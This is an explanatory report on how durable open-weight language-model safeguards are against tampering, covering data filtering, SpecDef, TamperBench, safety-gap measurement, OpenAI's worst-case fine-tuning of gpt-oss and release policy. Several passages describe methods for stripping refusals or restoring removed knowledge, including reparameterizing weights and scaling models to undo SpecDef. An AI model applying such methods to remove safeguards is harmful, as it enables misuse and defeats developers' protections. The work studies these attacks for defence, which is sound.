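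Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

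Without the measures, then, the new model would have gained 57.5 points on its predecessor, and the measures removed 9.5 of those, about a sixth. The model Moonshot prepared for release was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. These scores also don't measure how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost points. O'Brien calls the results weak and complains that the headlines missed this. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a narrower goal than making a model that cannot hack. The company also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, a use that deeper filtering would have damaged.

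### Does missing information make relearning slow?

The case for filtering assumes that a model without dangerous information will be slow to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that this does not follow. They measure what a model retains by mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If a filter removes every document in a harmful collection $\mathcal{D}_H$, and nothing else in training depends on that collection, then the trained weights $\Theta$ reveal nothing about it:

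$$I(\mathcal{D}_H; \Theta) = 0.$$

This equation describes the weights at release and puts no limit on how fast they can change afterwards. Rosati and colleagues give an example with a single weight. The input $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the task is to output the same number. The model outputs $aX$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$, so that the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. The model's error when someone trains it on the task is

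$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

At $a = 0$ the gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. One step is enough because the input already contained everything the model needed. A language model trained on a lot of harmless biology could be in a similar position, with only some specific facts missing.

Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, but some can be fine-tuned faster than others. An attacker can therefore convert a model's weights to a faster-learning set before fine-tuning. This takes little compute and no extra data. Rosati and colleagues tried this on the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from Deep Ignorance. They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP's biosecurity questions, holding back 100 to test whether the learning carried over. The scores are averages of three runs.

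| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Training the filtered model on some of the questions erased its disadvantage on them. On the held-out questions, which are better evidence of what it had learned about the subject, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6. That is six questions out of 100, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance.

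The result in the last row is the hardest to reconcile with Deep Ignorance. This model was trained on all the dangerous material, yet after rewriting it did slightly worse on the held-out questions than the filtered model. So slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Anyone who wants to guarantee a filter's tamper resistance has to consider both the published weights and the fastest-relearning equivalent weights that an attacker could easily reach.

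The experiment does not overturn the earlier one, however. Rosati and colleagues trained on test questions for 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000. Rosati's group also used WMDP's full set of biosecurity questions, including those that other models could answer without reading the question, so some of the improvement may reflect better guessing rather than more knowledge of biology. In their introduction, they call the tamper resistance in Deep Ignorance "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written, but they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which fits the evidence better. They also accept that filtering can slow an attack in practice. O'Brien's reassessment does not address the experiment, and his doubts are based on the older problems of fine-tuning and supplied text.

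Other work from 2026 suggests that filtering has real effects at more than one scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of pretraining made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and no worse at predicting others. The effect grew as model size increased from 35 million weights to 3 billion, which is encouraging because one might expect larger models to fill the gap more easily. But sorting proteins by the organism they come from is simpler than finding every dangerous passage on the web. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens of text rather than whole documents. The protein study cites their results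 alongside Deep Ignorance as evidence that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation to undo than safeguards added after pretraining.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the pretraining text. They also alternated ordinary pretraining steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between this resistance and performance on other text improved as models got larger.

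Rosati and colleagues' results are a reason to check that such a slowdown also occurs when fine-tuning starts from other, equivalent sets of weights. If it does, attackers would need more text on the dangerous subject, which O'Brien and colleagues think is the obstacle that matters most. Finding 20 times as much text may be hard even for an attacker with enough computing power to easily run 20 times as many steps.

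## How can a developer tell how long a safeguard will last?

A developer choosing among filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training needs to know how much work an attacker would need to defeat each one. Ideally, the developer would have a proof that no attack can succeed with less than a certain amount of work, because a test covers only the attacks someone thought to try.

### What a proof can promise

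Rosati and colleagues, whose February 2026 paper timed attacks on RMU, RepNoise and TAR, also tried to explain such delays mathematically. Each step of fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss (here, the model's error on the attacker's examples), which is reliable only over a short distance. A long step overshoots where the slope changes quickly, so training needs shorter steps and more of them. The constant $L$ is an upper limit on how quickly the slope changes, or how sharply the loss curves.

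For accelerated gradient descent, the fastest method that uses slopes alone, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees success is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights, $\theta_*$ for the weights with the lowest loss, and $\epsilon$ for how far above that loss the attacker is willing to stop. The number of steps grows with the square root of $L$, so a hundredfold increase in $L$ means about ten times as many steps.

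The formula gives a number of steps that will be enough for the attacker. No method that uses only slopes can guarantee fewer steps for every loss with the same $L$, but a particular model's loss may require far fewer. The formula also assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, which a language model's loss generally isn't. A second bound in the paper, for ordinary gradient descent, drops that assumption and grows with the square of $L$, but it also gives a sufficient number of steps, not a minimum. A developer who raises $L$ can therefore expect slower training, but cannot calculate how long the safeguard is sure to hold.

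Rosati and colleagues designed a method called SpecDef (spectral deformation) to raise $L$ as far as a developer likes. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch an input. A very large singular value in one layer tends to make the whole model's loss function sharply curved. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor of thousands or more, then adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model answers as before. But an attacker's training either takes steps too small for the computer's arithmetic to register or becomes unstable and ruins the model.

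On Llama 3.1, with a factor of 10,000, every attempt to restore biosecurity knowledge wrecked the model within about a dozen steps. Before an attack, ability scores moved by no more than a point, even at a factor of a billion. Too small a factor could speed up an attack. SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, even harmless fine-tuning, so it would be no use to the hospital or the translators.

The same paper proves a limit on this approach. If $M$ is the largest singular value in the protected model, an attacker who understands the method can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by working with a model about $k$ times as large. For $M$ of one million, doubling the size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling reduces it to 100. In an experiment on a small model, making the safeguard a hundred times stronger, from a factor of 100,000 to 10 million, raised the size of the model needed to undo it only from about four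 times the original to ten times.

The limit applies to any method that slows training by enlarging singular values. Under the paper's assumptions, enlarging them is the only way to raise curvature without bound while leaving the model's answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, and expect them to deter only attackers with little skill or money. They add that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognises it.

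### What a fair test needs

Since no proof gives a minimum time, a developer has to attack the model and measure how long the safeguard lasts. Testing laboratories do this with safes, and may rate one for 15 minutes against a burglar with particular tools. The buyer then knows how long the safe should hold and against whom. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" includes neither a time nor a type of attacker.

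The threat model, which describes the attacker's skills and resources, corresponds to the burglar's tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

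The repeat tests of TAR and RepNoise showed why each attack has to be run several times, and why someone other than the safeguard's inventor should run the tests. A fair test also has to use varied attacks and measure the model's ordinary ability alongside its safety, since a model that complies with every request but produces nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides public software for tests of this kind. Its main experiment covered 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added safeguards such as TAR and circuit breaking. The nine attacks ranged from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate removal of refusals. For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings, about 7,500 trials in all, and kept the most harmful result. Another model scored the answers to harmful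 requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that rule, the search for the most harmful result could leave a model much less capable. One version of Qwen appeared highly harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The attack that did the most damage overall was the worst one for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that attack would have underestimated the worst score for the other seven. The TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary Llama 3. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from ignoring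 the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability, but the results depended heavily on the threat model. After the team tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, one model scored only 0.07 under that attack. Under the full-strength version, every model protected with Booster or TAR scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so readers would need to know the threat model to interpret it.

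The experiment tested refusals but not filtered training data, and it mostly used small models, although a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93 in a shorter trial. The harmfulness score agreed only moderately with three other measures. The main results record the worst outcome of a search, so they show that a safeguard can fail but not how much effort it took to break it.

### How much the safeguard was hiding

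Developers usually test the version they intend to release, with its refusals intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, show how misleading this can be for an open-weight model. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

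The safety gap is the difference between this figure after someone removes the safeguards and the figure at release. The team measured it in Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and in Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% at release and rose to as much as 95% once safeguards were removed. The product of accuracy and compliance was therefore below 0.05 for most released models, whatever their size. At 95% compliance, it would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the smallest model, which runs on a laptop, and the largest, which needs a rack of specialised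 processors.

The measure is crude because its questions about dangerous knowledge are themselves harmless, and a model may do worse on truly dangerous ones. A model that knew nothing, guessed on WMDP and complied with everything would still score 0.25. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of written answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, damage that the multiple-choice questions didn't detect, though another removal method did not lower it. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Their case for testing a model in both states doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap.

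### Steps, money and skill

Researchers usually report a safeguard's strength in training steps, partly because steps are easy to count. The number depends on the attacker's choices. In Rosati and colleagues' February tests, the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model had not passed 60% on the biosecurity questions after 510 steps at one training speed, but it passed 60% after 126 steps at a faster speed. Step counts also don't measure how long each step takes. Undoing SpecDef on the small model raised the time per step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5.

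Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a tenfold increase may cost an attacker only hundreds. A useful rating would give the money and time needed for computing, as well as the data and skill the attack requires. Data may be the largest expense for someone trying to teach a filtered model a specialised subject, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Skill matters more for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits direct attacks to well-resourced groups.

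Unlike a safe rated for 15 minutes, which delays every burglar by that long, a safeguard has to be removed only once, because other people can copy the altered model. Its rating therefore describes the work required of the first capable attacker willing to share.

### Assuming the safeguard will fail

A developer can avoid estimating a safeguard's lifetime by asking what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable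 as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The team compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with leading open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, often by a small margin. It scored above the expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

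The cybersecurity training raised the model's scores on professional-level hacking exercises by less than the margin of error, and the model remained below o3 on every test. Neither model completed an attack in the simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that further training on hacking did not fix, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

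OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, and the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded from these comparisons that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

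The test was unusually demanding, but it did not establish the most that fine-tuning could achieve. The team had limited training data and simple tools, and it did not try to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. It also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the test probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the model. OpenAI can still police such attempts on its own service, but not on a downloaded gpt-oss.

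Comparing a new model with existing ones has a further weakness, also found in NTIA's marginal-risk approach, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open-weight model is allowed to exceed the best existing one by 4 points on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases could then raise the level by 40 points, even though every developer had shown that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In practice, that means setting a fixed limit on what the altered model can do, regardless of what other companies have released.

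### What developers report and what guidance asks

Few developers publish worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of widely downloaded model families that ten organisations released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation reported tampering tests. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do such work without publishing it. The count, published in 2026, also does not cover models released that year.

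In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release. They want developers to compare each model with existing tools and to review periodically whether a series of small increases has made further releases too dangerous. They also recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and new tests whenever the training or release method changes materially. However, their framework relies on an overall judgement of risk rather than a single numerical test, which leaves developers considerable room to decide in their own favour.

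The official requirements that Tse and colleagues describe are more general. The European Union's code of practice requires developers of open general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, conduct adversarial tests and report serious incidents. A Chinese standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

Test results can also inform how a company releases a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety and the risks of a particular setting. Tse and colleagues would allow full release only if the risk remains broadly acceptable after someone alters the model. They suggest staged release or access for approved users if the risk is higher but tolerable, and no release if it exceeds their limits.

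Z.AI described a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access through the company's service, and the weights came last. This order gives a company time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights, but it does not make the safeguards harder to remove.
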